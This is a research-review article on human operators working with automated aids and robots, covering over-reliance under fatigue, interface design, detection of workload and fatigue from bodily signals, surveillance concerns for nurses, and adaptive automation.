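In an experiment in Berlin, students checked an automated aid's diagnoses more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed faults correctly until near the end of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students whose second session was during the day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 whose second session was at night. At night the students spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses, 22.7 seconds instead of 19.6, and looked at slightly more of the relevant readings.

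The researchers think the students knew they were impaired and compensated by being careful. The extra care made the night session more effortful, by the students' own ratings, and slowed their responses to a secondary task. Half of them had an aid that would also carry out the repair once they confirmed it. With its help, they identified faults as quickly at night as during the day, but when they had to work without it at the end of the session, they had more trouble at night than during the day.

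The study does not establish that tired nurses are safe from over-reliance. The researchers had explicitly warned the students to check, and the comparison is based on one error per person. A student in a quiet simulation also has a few extra seconds to check, which a nurse with six patients may not have. The researchers suggest that the extra checking may occur mainly when the overall workload is fairly low.

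A later study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), analysed 36 military personnel who searched sonar images for underwater threats over about 24 hours awake. Software marked possible targets, with some errors. The participants' hit rate with the software stayed close to 79% throughout, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. The software may not be why the hit rate held steady, because it made no difference when participants were rested and the study never tested tired people without it. If confidence becomes unreliable, a system that asks tired operators how sure they are and sends only the doubtful cases to a colleague could miss errors that they feel sure about.

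### Making people check

Designers can try to prevent over-reliance by making people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked for the person's own decision before showing the AI's advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the advice immediately with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may help less when operators are tired.

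Asking for the user's own judgement first can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer overall. Reading an X-ray involves forming an opinion anyway, so writing it down adds little time. A nurse who gets a warning about a patient in another bay would first have to go and form an opinion.

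A deliberate pause always takes time, and its cost is easy to estimate. Suppose a pause takes *s* seconds, the system is wrong a share *e* of the time, and the pause raises the share of errors that people catch by *g*. Then the time spent for each extra error caught is

*s* / (*e* × *g*)

If 2% of recommendations are wrong and a 20-second pause on each one raises the share of errors nurses catch from 60% to 80%, catching one more error takes 20 / (0.02 × 0.2) = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, of nursing time. That could be worthwhile for a dangerous drug but not for a routine reminder. If the hospital uses the pause only for a group of recommendations that are wrong 6% of the time, catching one more error takes about 28 minutes.

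The calculation holds only if the pause works as well on a tired person as on a fresh one and the nurse spends it checking, and neither is certain. Someone with a queue of tasks may use the 20 seconds to start another one, so the pause adds an interruption without solving the original problem. As the system gets more accurate, each extra error caught takes more waiting time, so a pause that makes sense when a hospital first installs a system may stop making sense after an upgrade.

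Where possible, it's better to build the check into work the nurse would do anyway. The message about the breathing rate does this, because a nurse who goes to the patient will look at their breathing first.

### Screens for operating robots

A remote robot operator relies on the display for everything they know about the robot's surroundings. Extra cameras can show more, but the operator then has to combine several views and work out which way "left" is in each.

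In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors*, Ramos, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had operators steer a robot arm to cut a shape from styrofoam with a hot wire. Operators had three camera feeds, a virtual model of the scene and one attempt at each cut. Thirteen people compared two ways of steering. The control directions stayed fixed in one and matched the operator's selected camera view in the other. Matching the controls to the view improved cut quality by about one point on a ten-point scale.

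Another 13 people compared two screen layouts. One showed a single large camera view beside the virtual model, and operators changed cameras by clicking on the model. The other showed all the camera feeds in one window. Ramos and colleagues had expected the single view to be less demanding, but people found it more frustrating, and neither mental workload nor performance differed significantly between the layouts. Hiding the other feeds may have saved little effort because operators had to keep switching cameras to find information. The study did not correct for its many comparisons, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

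When several operators work together, they also need to know what the others are doing. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, asked eight pairs of people to deal with a simulated nuclear accident. One person flew a drone that could detect radiation, while the other drove a ground robot that could close a valve and rescue a dummy. Each pair worked in three conditions:

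| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 seconds | 352 seconds | 385 seconds |
| Collisions per trial | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Workload, by questionnaire (0–100) | 38 | 58 | 42 |

For pairs in the same room, the shared display improved performance but didn't significantly reduce workload. Being in the same room greatly reduced workload, even with an identical display. Pairs who were apart used 250 words per trial, compared with 158 when together, because they had to describe what they could otherwise have pointed at or seen.

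The shared display showed both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras around the building, whereas people with separate displays saw only their own robot's camera. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra camera views rather than from sharing a display. The participants were mostly students who were neither tired nor responsible for a real robot. Still, a company that lets its robot supervisors work from home should probably check whether doing so raises their workload, because a better display may not make up for the extra work.

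### The robotic crash cart

Emergency teams keep drugs and equipment in a crash cart, a wheeled cabinet of drawers, and can lose time looking for the right drawer. In *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart*, Taylor, Tanjim and colleagues built a motorised version that could drive to a team member and open a recommended drawer. A researcher controlled it remotely at a two-day medical training event, where four teams used the robot and nine used an ordinary cart in simulated emergencies.

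People who worked with the robot reported an average workload of 56.8 out of 100, compared with 64.0 for those with the ordinary cart. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis compared individuals rather than teams, and teammates were rating the same emergency. With only four robot teams, one or two easier sessions could explain the difference.

The same people gave the robot a usability score of 39.4 out of 100, which counts as unacceptable on that scale. Most missed the signal when drawers opened and searched through several as usual. The cart's sudden movements startled people during critical tasks, and its motors kept them from pushing it out of the way. One participant yelled at it because it moved while they were trying to get something out.

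An opening drawer is a visual signal with no explanation, and the people it was meant for were looking at a patient. In the next version, Taylor and colleagues replaced it with drawer lights, speech and alert sounds. Four clinicians who saw a demonstration liked the idea of hearing a drug's full name and also wanted lights inside the drawers. They did not use the new cart in an emergency, where they would have to hear its speech over the team's voices. Taylor and colleagues also concluded that a cart should drive mostly outside the patient's room, and that inside the room it should help only when asked.

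## Can a system tell that its operator is tired or overloaded?

A system can't measure tiredness or overload directly. It has to infer them from signals it can record, such as slow replies or widened pupils, all of which also change for other reasons.

### What the measures capture

The simplest method is to ask. NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also go through all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. If *r* is the rating on a scale and *w* is the number of times the person picked it, the score is

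workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings. The score describes a task as the person remembers it, so it can help a designer compare two interfaces afterwards. It can't help a system decide whether to interrupt in the next minute, because filling in the form is itself an interruption. The score also relies on people's judgement of themselves, which is unreliable after sleep loss.

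Reaction-time tests count slow responses and can detect sleep loss in three minutes. But the operator has to stop work to take one, which removes the other tasks that cause overload, so the tests measure overload poorly. A result can also go out of date during a shift, since a nurse who does well at 9 p.m. may be impaired at 5 a.m.

Other measures can run in the background while the operator works:

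| Measure | What it responds to | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Eye closure (share of time the eyelids are nearly shut) | Sleepiness | Looking down, glasses |
| Pupil size | Mental effort, arousal | Light |
| Heart rate and its variability | Effort, stress | Walking, lifting, caffeine |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, through sweat | Room temperature |
| Brain signals | Alertness, mental effort | Movements of the eyes and jaw |
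| Speech | The demands of talking, stress | Language, background noise |
| Traces of work, such as reply times and hours on shift | Performance, probable fatigue | Harder cases, work away from the screen |

The last column is a bigger problem for the nurse than for the robot supervisor. The supervisor sits in steady light, facing a screen that could hold a camera. The nurse walks between dark bays and a bright corridor, lifts patients and looks down at syringes, so pupils, heart rate and eyelids would change many times an hour even in a nurse who was coping well.

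Records of how someone works, such as reply times, need no extra equipment, but they are ambiguous too. A nurse may reply slowly because of tiredness or because a patient needed help getting to the toilet. Fast work isn't a reliable sign of carelessness either, since the English mammogram readers got faster without getting worse at finding cancer.

### Building an estimator

Because single measures are ambiguous, researchers usually train a model to estimate the operator's state from several. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) does this using only a microphone. It estimates speech workload, the part of overall workload that comes from a task's demands on a person's ability to talk. A system could use this estimate to decide whether to ask for a spoken or a typed answer, but the estimate is little help in detecting that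 someone is overwhelmed but silent.

A model learns from labelled examples. Nobody can observe workload, so the researchers created it by varying the difficulty of a task. Thirty volunteers supervised a simulated uncrewed aircraft, keeping a drifting dot centred, resetting gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls. One instrument a minute went out of range in the easiest condition and 20 in the hardest, where radio calls also came much more often. A modelling tool then labelled each moment with a speech workload between 0 and 4. It based the labels on what the task required, not what the volunteer did, so a label was wrong if someone answered a radio call late or missed it.

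In the second step, software turned the sound into features, which are numbers that a model can use. It analyzed the audio in five-second windows, each starting one second after the previous one. For each window, it calculated seven numbers: the speaking rate, plus the average and variability of the loudness, the pitch and the presence of a voice. In the third step, a small neural network learned to estimate the label from these numbers.

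It is easiest to overrate an estimator at the last step, testing. Neighbouring five-second stretches of audio overlap by four seconds, so dividing them at random into training and test sets would put nearly identical sounds in both. The model could then do well by memorising people's voices. To avoid this, Fortune and colleagues trained the model on 29 people and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had left out each person once. They also ran an easier test, on a second day's recordings of people already in the training data, and a harder one, with a model trained only on 18 other people working alongside a robot.

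| Test | Error, low workload | Error, normal workload | Error, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, second day | 155% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| New people, same task | 113% | 23% | 12% |
| New people, training on a different task | 113% | 45% | 28% |

The error is the typical size of a mistake as a percentage of the average label. At normal and high workload, the model did far worse on people it had not been trained on, and worse still when the task had also changed. Fortune and colleagues had hoped for an overall error below 5%, but the model missed that target in all three tests. At low workload, the percentages are large partly because the average label is small. But for new people the mistakes were also larger in absolute terms than at high workload, which is a serious weakness if the model is meant to detect bored robot supervisors.

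These figures are also flattering because they include only moments when the label and the voice detector agreed about whether the person was speaking. The software estimates zero whenever it detects no voice, so every silent moment in this selection counts as a perfect answer. When the researchers included all the data, the error for new people rose to 330%. Always guessing the average label would have given an error of about 240%. The correlation between estimates and labels was 0.077, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, although another table in the paper gives 0.33 for what appears to be the same test.

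Fortune and colleagues are probably right to attribute much of the disagreement to the labels, since people often spoke at unexpected times. But if the labels are wrong, they can't be used to measure how accurate the estimator is. A hospital would find it even harder to get good labels, because it can't deliberately overload nurses for 15 minutes at a time.

### Checking one bodily signal against another

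Another approach is to compare the estimate with a second bodily signal. In *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Yang and Deng (2026) had 24 people hold the end of a robot arm and guide a marker along a path on a ridged board. Each person did this 36 times, for four minutes at a time, in rooms that varied in temperature, noise and light.

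The system combined four features. Three came from the robot's sensors: how much the person's sideways force varied, how much of the force was not pressing into the board, and how jerky the movement was. The fourth was skin conductance compared with a 15-second rest beforehand. The system gave the movement features more weight on curved parts of the path, and gave skin conductance less weight as the task went on because it tends to drift.

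The researchers used pupil size as the reference. For each person, they set the basic weights using the pupils of the other 23, then checked whether the estimate rose and fell with that person's own pupil size. The average correlation was 0.308, and it was positive for 23 of the 24. At a correlation of this size, one measure accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other. The correlation was above 0.6 for the best-matched participant and below 0.1 for some others, so a company couldn't assume the system would work equally well for all its staff.

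Within the first, middle and last thirds of a trial, the average correlations were only 0.002, 0.112 and 0.068. These figures are rough, because each third contains only two or three of the 30-second averages that the researchers compared, but they suggest that much of the agreement came from slow changes over the whole four minutes. A system that has to decide whether to send a message at a given moment needs to detect faster changes.

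More complicated models didn't help much. A neural network given the same four features reached 0.313, and two networks that also used the previous 30 seconds did worse. This suggests that the features contain limited information about pupil size. Pupil size is also only an indirect sign of workload, and two such signs can agree because both reflect excitement or discomfort. The study did not test whether a high estimate predicted mistakes.

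### When the body changes and the work doesn't

*Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (Chen, Wang and Deng, 2026), a smaller study using the same robot task, found that bodily signals can change without a matching change in performance. Twelve students traced the path at 18, 24 and 30 °C. Their skin conductance was higher in the two warmer rooms than in the cool one, but their average tracing error stayed between 8.4 and 8.7 millimetres. Neither muscle activity nor the pupil-based measure of mental workload changed significantly. The students' ratings of their own comfort were almost unrelated to how accurately or quickly they worked.

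Chen and colleagues conclude that people kept up their performance in the warmth by making more physiological effort. That happens in other settings too. The sleep-deprived students in Berlin, for example, found their extra checking effortful. If something similar happened here, the sensor detected extra effort that a measure of performance would have missed.

But the sensor may have been responding to the temperature of the room, because warm people sweat and sweat conducts electricity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 24-person study that temperature affects skin conductance, and they took a new resting baseline in each condition to reduce the problem. In the 12-person study, noise at 85 decibels, about as loud as heavy machinery, did not significantly raise skin conductance, although one might expect it to demand extra effort too. But skin conductance was no higher at 30 °C than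 at 24 °C, which sweating alone doesn't explain either. Each temperature was also tested on a separate visit to the laboratory, so differences between days, such as how well the electrodes stuck, could have contributed.

With 12 participants, the study is also too small to rule out other changes. Median muscle effort was about a third higher at 30 °C than at 18 °C, but the difference was not statistically significant.

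A designer needs to know whether the operator will miss or mishandle the next message, so a sign of effort is useful only if it predicts later mistakes. That's plausible, since a supervisor who is barely keeping up may have no capacity left when three robots stop at once. Researchers could test it by taking operators who are currently performing equally well and checking whether those with higher readings make more mistakes over the next half hour. Unless the readings pass such a test, a system that treats them as overload could hold back messages from operators whose readings are high only because they are warm.

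### Surgeons at a robot's console

Robotic surgery looks like a good setting for detecting fatigue because the surgeon moves the instruments through hand controls at a console, and the equipment can record every movement. *A System for Surgeon Fatigue Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Paul and Pandya, 2025) describes a monitor built for the da Vinci surgical robot. It tracks how often the instruments collide, how often the surgeon blinks and how much of the available workspace the surgeon uses, and it warns the surgeon immediately when these measures suggest fatigue.

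In a test, the system detected simulated signs of fatigue, including reduced blinking, abrupt tool movements and inefficient use of the workspace, and gave timely warnings. This shows that the software recognises the patterns its designers chose, but not that tired surgeons produce those patterns or that rested surgeons don't. People also blink less when they look hard at something, so a low blink rate could mean that the surgeon is concentrating on a difficult part of the operation, which would be a bad moment for a warning.

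Paul and Pandya say the system still needs human studies and clinical trials. A first study could have the same surgeons do a practice task after a normal night's sleep and after a night on call, with the warnings switched off, and compare the recordings. If the monitor can't distinguish the two conditions, there would be no reason to try it during operations.

### How often would the signal be right?

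Even a detector that had passed such tests would often signal overload wrongly at work, because overload is usually less common there than in an experiment. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity checks once a minute. In 1,000 checks, it signals overload correctly in 85 of the 100 overloaded minutes and falsely in 135 of the other 900. Only 85 of its 220 signals are therefore correct, a positive predictive value of about 39%, calculated in the same way as for patient alerts.

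More of the same detector's signals would be correct in a laboratory test where operators are overloaded more often. On the first day of Fortune and colleagues' experiment, for example, each volunteer spent equal time at low, normal and high workload. If operators are overloaded for a third of the test, about 74% of this detector's signals are correct, with no change to its sensitivity or specificity. Anyone who buys a detector because of that figure will find that a smaller share of its signals are correct in everyday use.

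Accuracy, the share of all checks that are right, is misleading in a different way. This detector is 85% accurate, but a device that never signalled overload would be right 90% of the time while missing every case.

To make 80% of the signals correct without losing sensitivity, the designer would have to raise specificity to nearly 98%. An easier option is to wait for two signals in a row. If the detector's mistakes were independent from one minute to the next, this would raise the share of correct signals to 78%, though the system would recognise only 72 of the 100 overloaded minutes. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a warm room or an unusual voice affects the second reading as much as the first.

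Whether 39% is good enough depends on how the system uses the estimate. A wrong estimate might only delay a routine reminder, or it might hold back an urgent warning.

### Surveillance and consent

Even an accurate sensor gives an employer new information about its staff, and many nurses already feel watched. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. Behavioural tracking is a broad term, so the figure doesn't show how many work with systems that estimate their fatigue or workload.

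In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses who answered patients' calls for Kaiser, a large American health group, said managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes. They also described software that tried to predict each day whether they were being unproductive. In 2024 Kaiser tested an AI tool that rated empathy and tone of voice, and one nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time." The test ended that November, but union representatives heard that it might return. Kaiser told The Markup that it doesn't use average call times to assess staff and that people review what its tools produce. It declined to answer questions about the voice tool.

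Fortune and colleagues used the pitch and loudness of a voice to estimate speech workload, and both can also be used to score tone. A hospital that installed microphones to learn when nurses are too busy to talk would therefore have much of the equipment it needs to score their tone. Errors in those scores could also be unfair. A Kaiser worker on a union committee about AI worried that the tone tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. Fortune and colleagues note that their estimator handles only English and that other languages may use pitch differently. A model that misread a particular accent would misjudge the same people on every shift, and a good average accuracy could hide the problem.

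Monitoring can also change what it measures. One Kaiser nurse wanted to comfort a woman who had just learned that she was dying of cancer, but held back for fear of lowering a performance score. A nurse who knew that slow replies counted as a sign of fatigue might answer messages quickly without reading them. Monitoring may itself be stressful. The Markup describes a 2023 survey of call centres in four countries, in which workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them were more likely to feel emotionally drained. A survey can't show that the monitoring caused this, but a sensor that made people tense could increase the signals it was meant to detect.

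Few nurses seem to have much say in which AI tools their workplace uses. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports a survey in which 19% said nurses have a real part in choosing these tools, 40% said nurses have no meaningful input and 41% were unsure. In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, 60% of more than 2,300 nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI, though union members may be more critical than other nurses.

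*Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that some unions have bargained for notice of new AI tools, but it quotes a nurse who said that hospitals don't always give it. Notice is also less than consent, because a nurse who can refuse a sensor only by changing jobs has little real choice. Consent means little unless the system works acceptably without the sensor and managers can't see who has switched it off.

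One reply to the privacy objection is to process the data locally. A device could analyse a nurse's voice or eyes, delete the recording within seconds and pass on only whether the nurse seems overloaded. Nobody could then listen to the conversations later. But the overload signals are also sensitive, because a few months of them would show which nurses tire soonest, so the device would have to delete them too. Even then, colleagues might work out that a nurse was overloaded if the system kept sending them that nurse's alerts.

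Another reply is to show the estimate only to the worker. This could help someone who hasn't noticed how tired they are, without giving managers a score to judge them by. The surgical monitor does roughly this by warning the surgeon. But Paul and Pandya also suggest using its data to plan future schedules, which would require someone else to see it. Private use is hard to promise partly because planning safer schedules is a reasonable aim. A private warning also does little for a nurse who has nobody to take over.

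The third reply is that an employer can often learn enough from facts that scheduled designs already use and staff can check, such as hours worked. In Wells and Park's composite account, Susan works from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. She had asked not to work that shift but could find nobody able to override the scheduling software. Her hospital can tell from her hours, without a camera, that she may be tired by morning.

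A sensor could still detect changes that a roster doesn't show, such as a quiet night suddenly becoming busy. To measure how much the sensor adds, a hospital can predict missed messages from the roster alone, then from the roster and sensor together, and compare the accuracy for staff who were not in the training data. If the sensor barely improves the predictions, it would be hard to justify asking nurses to wear it.

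## Does changing the system's behaviour to match the operator's state help?

Estimating the operator's state is useful only if the system can respond in a way that helps. Adaptive automation changes how much it does, or how it communicates, as that state changes. For example, the robot supervisor's software might answer the easier questions itself while several robots are waiting, and stop once the queue has cleared. People often do better with such help than with none, but they might do just as well if the help were always on.

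### The adaptation loop

Adaptive automation works as a loop. The system estimates the operator's state, compares the estimate with a threshold, changes the task or the display if the estimate has crossed it, and then estimates again. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the first four triggers in this table, along with combinations of them. The examples are invented:

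| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A third robot stops | Designers must foresee the event, and some operators would cope without help |
| Performance | The supervisor misses two questions | Help comes only after mistakes have begun |
| Bodily signals | Heart rate rises | The signals also change for other reasons |
| A model | Software expects overload at 6 a.m. | It treats everyone alike |
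| The operator's request | The supervisor presses a button | A busy person may not have time to ask |

The system can take over some of the operator's work or change how it communicates. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) gives the example of someone passing on urgent information by voice while alarms sound. Automating a visual task would do little to help that person, because the conflict is between talking and listening. Showing the alarm as a light would remove that conflict.

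### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose a system estimates workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and helps whenever the estimate is above 70. An operator's workload is 75, so help starts and lowers it to 60. Help then stops, and workload returns to 75. The system will keep turning help on and off even though the job hasn't changed and every estimate is correct.

Separate thresholds for starting and stopping help can prevent it from repeatedly switching on and off. Suppose help lowers workload by 15 points, starts above 70 and stops below 50. It stays on when workload drops to 60. When workload falls below 50 and help stops, workload without help would be below 65, which is too low to start it again.

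This works because the help lowers workload by 15 points and the thresholds are 20 points apart. If the help lowered workload by 30 points, the operator would go from 75 to 45, help would stop and the switching would return. In general, if *U* is the upper threshold, *L* the lower one, *h* the amount by which help lowers workload and *e* the largest error in an estimate, the system avoids switching back and forth under a steady load when

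*U* − *L* ≥ *h* + 2*e*

With errors of up to 5 points either way, the thresholds in the example would have to be 25 points apart. A designer could also give help in smaller steps, which reduces *h*.

SAHRTA, the system that Heard and colleagues built for people who supervise robots, automates tasks when predicted performance falls below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 and returns them when it rises above 0.85. It also starts helping after three overload readings in a row and stops after three underload readings. The readings come every five seconds, but each uses 30 seconds of data. The first and third therefore share 20 seconds, so a cough or a burst of noise could affect all three.

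Frequent switching can raise workload because operators have to keep checking which tasks are theirs. Heard and colleagues cite earlier work that called this a "yo-yo effect". But if a system checks whether to switch only every five minutes, an operator could stay overloaded for nearly that long.

### What the experiments compared

Taking work away from busy people usually improves how they do the rest, whatever triggers the help. To find out whether adapting to the operator's state adds anything, researchers need to compare it with the same help left on all the time and with the same amount of help given at random times. The first comparison shows whether switching the help off is worthwhile, and the second shows whether the timing matters.

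In a 2007 experiment, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell compared help timed to high workload with help given at random to operators of simulated uncrewed aircraft. A neural network turned on the timed help when it detected high workload from the operator's bodily signals. Operators performed better with timed help than with none, and the improvement was significantly greater than with random help. It was also greater when the researchers set the trigger for each operator individually than when they based it on the group's average. This is good evidence that timing can matter, at least in a simulator, but the comparison with random help can't show whether constant help would have worked as well.

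Parasuraman and colleagues compared adaptive help with fixed help. Sixteen young adults each flew twelve five-minute missions in which they identified targets seen by a drone, rerouted a ground robot, answered radio calls and watched a map for symbols that moved. In some missions, software took over target identification halfway through. In others, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes up to then. The first two rows of results are for the second half of the missions:

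| | No help | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Fixed and adaptive help differed significantly in map changes noticed and in workload, though not on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that adaptation produced an extra benefit. But nearly everyone noticed fewer than half of the early changes, so the adaptive help came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as the fixed help. Excluding the people who had managed without it didn't change the statistical results. Better timing therefore can't explain the 15-point difference in map changes noticed. Chance or some unnoticed difference between the missions is a more likely explanation.

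In the SAHRTA experiment, ten people worked without adaptation and eight with it. They walked between four screens to track a target, reset gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls. In the busiest periods, people took an average of 9.8 seconds to respond to a radio call without adaptation and 3.5 to 5.1 seconds with it, depending on the version. People with adaptation also rated these periods as less demanding, although the two groups' workload ratings for the whole session were almost identical. The experiment did not compare adaptation with constant or random help.

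Part of the benefit may have come from letting people change a radio's frequency by speaking, which was easier than walking to the screen and clicking. The system offered speech only when it judged it suitable, and the experiment doesn't show that this works better than offering it all the time. The speech recognition was also simulated and treated whatever people said as correct. Combining the adaptations didn't always help. In the busiest periods, people kept the fuel in range 68% of the time without adaptation, 93% when the system only automated tasks, 99% when it only changed how they interacted with it, and 61% when it did both. With so few people, some of these differences may be due to chance.

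A newer experiment compared different ways of deciding when to help. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, had 19 people do a similar set of tasks on one screen. A simple rule automated a task when estimated workload was too high. Two other systems used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions work best. One had finished learning from recordings of earlier participants, while the other went on learning during the session:

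| | Workload rule | Learned beforehand | Kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Failures on gauges and lights | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Failures on fuel | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Failures on radio calls | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Workload rating (1–5) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

No system was best on every measure. The system that kept learning from its operator did best on radio calls but had the highest workload rating, so adjusting more closely to a person doesn't necessarily make the work easier. The study did not test people working without help, with constant help or with random help.

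Before the experiment, Singh and colleagues used the recordings to predict how well a system would do with different kinds of information. Data about the tasks, such as how many gauges were out of range, contributed most. Adding workload estimates didn't improve the predicted score, and a system with only workload estimates was predicted to score slightly below one that acted at random. These predictions come from data on nine people, but they suggest trying the simplest trigger first, which for the robot supervisor might be the number of robots waiting for an answer.

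*Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes an adaptive interface for drone swarms but does not yet test whether adaptation helps. The interface would respond to blood oxygen in the front of the operator's brain, measured by shining light through the scalp. When workload rose, it could show groups of drones as coloured areas instead of showing each drone. The test had one participant, who was one of the researchers, and the interface did not yet respond to the measurements. The test found only trends in brain activity.

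*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a robotic assistant that clears blood when brain signals and eye movements suggest that the surgeon is under high mental demand. The workload estimates were 80% accurate. Surgical tasks took less time and felt less demanding with the assistant than when people controlled the suction themselves. This shows the value of automatic suction, but not whether triggering it by workload helps. A test of the trigger would compare this assistant with one that starts when its camera detects blood, since blood can need clearing even when the surgeon is coping easily.

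### Letting operators choose

Automation is called adaptable, as opposed to adaptive, when the operator sets the level of help. This avoids the need for a sensor and the privacy problems that come with one. Operators can also use knowledge that the system lacks. For example, before any sensor could detect a change in their state, a nurse who is about to give a family bad news could ask for routine messages to be held for 20 minutes.

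Experiments by Juergen Sauer and colleagues, published in 2012 and 2013, give some support to letting operators control the automation themselves. Under high stress, people who did so used more active strategies and were more confident than people with adaptive automation. Help triggered by poor performance sometimes led to higher perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety than help triggered by events or chosen by the operator. This may be because people take help that arrives after a mistake as criticism.

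The main objection is that tired people may not realise they need help, and overloaded people may have no attention to spare for choosing a setting. A system could suggest help and wait for the operator to accept, but the suggestion would be another interruption.

Operators could instead set the rules in advance. At the start of a shift, the robot supervisor could choose to have new requests sent to a colleague whenever three are waiting. The software would then apply the rule without asking, and the supervisor would know what to expect. The nurse's 20-minute pause could end automatically, so nobody has to remember to switch messages back on. Urgent alerts would still have to get through. These arrangements seem sensible, but they need testing with tired people, because someone who feels fresh at the start of a shift may choose too little help for the end of it.

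### Surprise and the return of control

A change that reduces an operator's work can still confuse them. If the software starts answering robots' questions without notice, the supervisor may answer a question the software has already answered, or wrongly assume that it has dealt with another. Parasuraman and colleagues announced in both speech and text that help was about to start. In SAHRTA, an icon beside each task turned green when the task was automated and red when it needed attention.

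When SAHRTA estimated that someone was visually overloaded, it turned the icons for their remaining tasks grey to give them less to look at. This also removed the red warnings when the person was probably least able to notice a problem without them. A safer design might keep the most urgent warning and hide the rest.

Operators can find it harder to take work back from an automated system than to hand it over, as the sleep-deprived students in Berlin did when they lost their automated aid. An adaptive system returns work when it estimates that the operator can cope, but the operator may not have followed what happened in the meantime. Automation may also stop when it reaches a problem it can't handle, which leaves the operator to take over at a difficult moment.

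In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied sudden changes in the number of drones by showing 34 people a series of seven-second clips. One drone disappeared in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. They were less accurate when the number of drones rose by eight or more from one clip to the next than when the number stayed the same. Some people said large increases made them feel stressed or panicked, although their workload ratings were no higher than for the same number of drones without a jump.

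After small reductions, such as from 12 drones to 10, workload ratings tended to stay higher than when there had been 10 all along. An adaptive system that moved two robots to a colleague and checked again immediately might therefore still estimate a high workload and move two more unnecessarily. Waiting a little before the next estimate would help. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots in small steps where possible. Their viewers only watched short clips and controlled nothing, so the results are a weak guide to how fast a real supervisor could take robots back. Still, returning one robot at a time, with a short summary of what it has been doing, would be a sensible starting point.

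### Help that is always on

If help does no harm when operators don't need it, it should probably stay on. Adapting to the operator's state makes more sense when the help has drawbacks, such as hiding useful detail or encouraging over-reliance.

Suppose an operator is overloaded for 100 of 1,000 minutes, and help is worth 1 unit in each of those minutes but does 0.05 units of harm in each of the others. Constant help is worth 100 − 45 = 55 units. An adaptive system with the 85% sensitivity and specificity used in an earlier example would help in 85 overloaded minutes and 135 others, which is worth about 78 units. If unneeded help did no harm, constant help would be worth 100 units and adaptive help 85.

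Each switch also does some harm. If that harm is 0.1 units, about 230 switches would cancel the adaptive system's advantage over constant help. Its 220 minutes of help would require 440 switches if each minute came separately, but only 44 if they came in blocks of ten. With the same sensor, an adaptive system can therefore be better or worse than constant help, depending on how often it switches.

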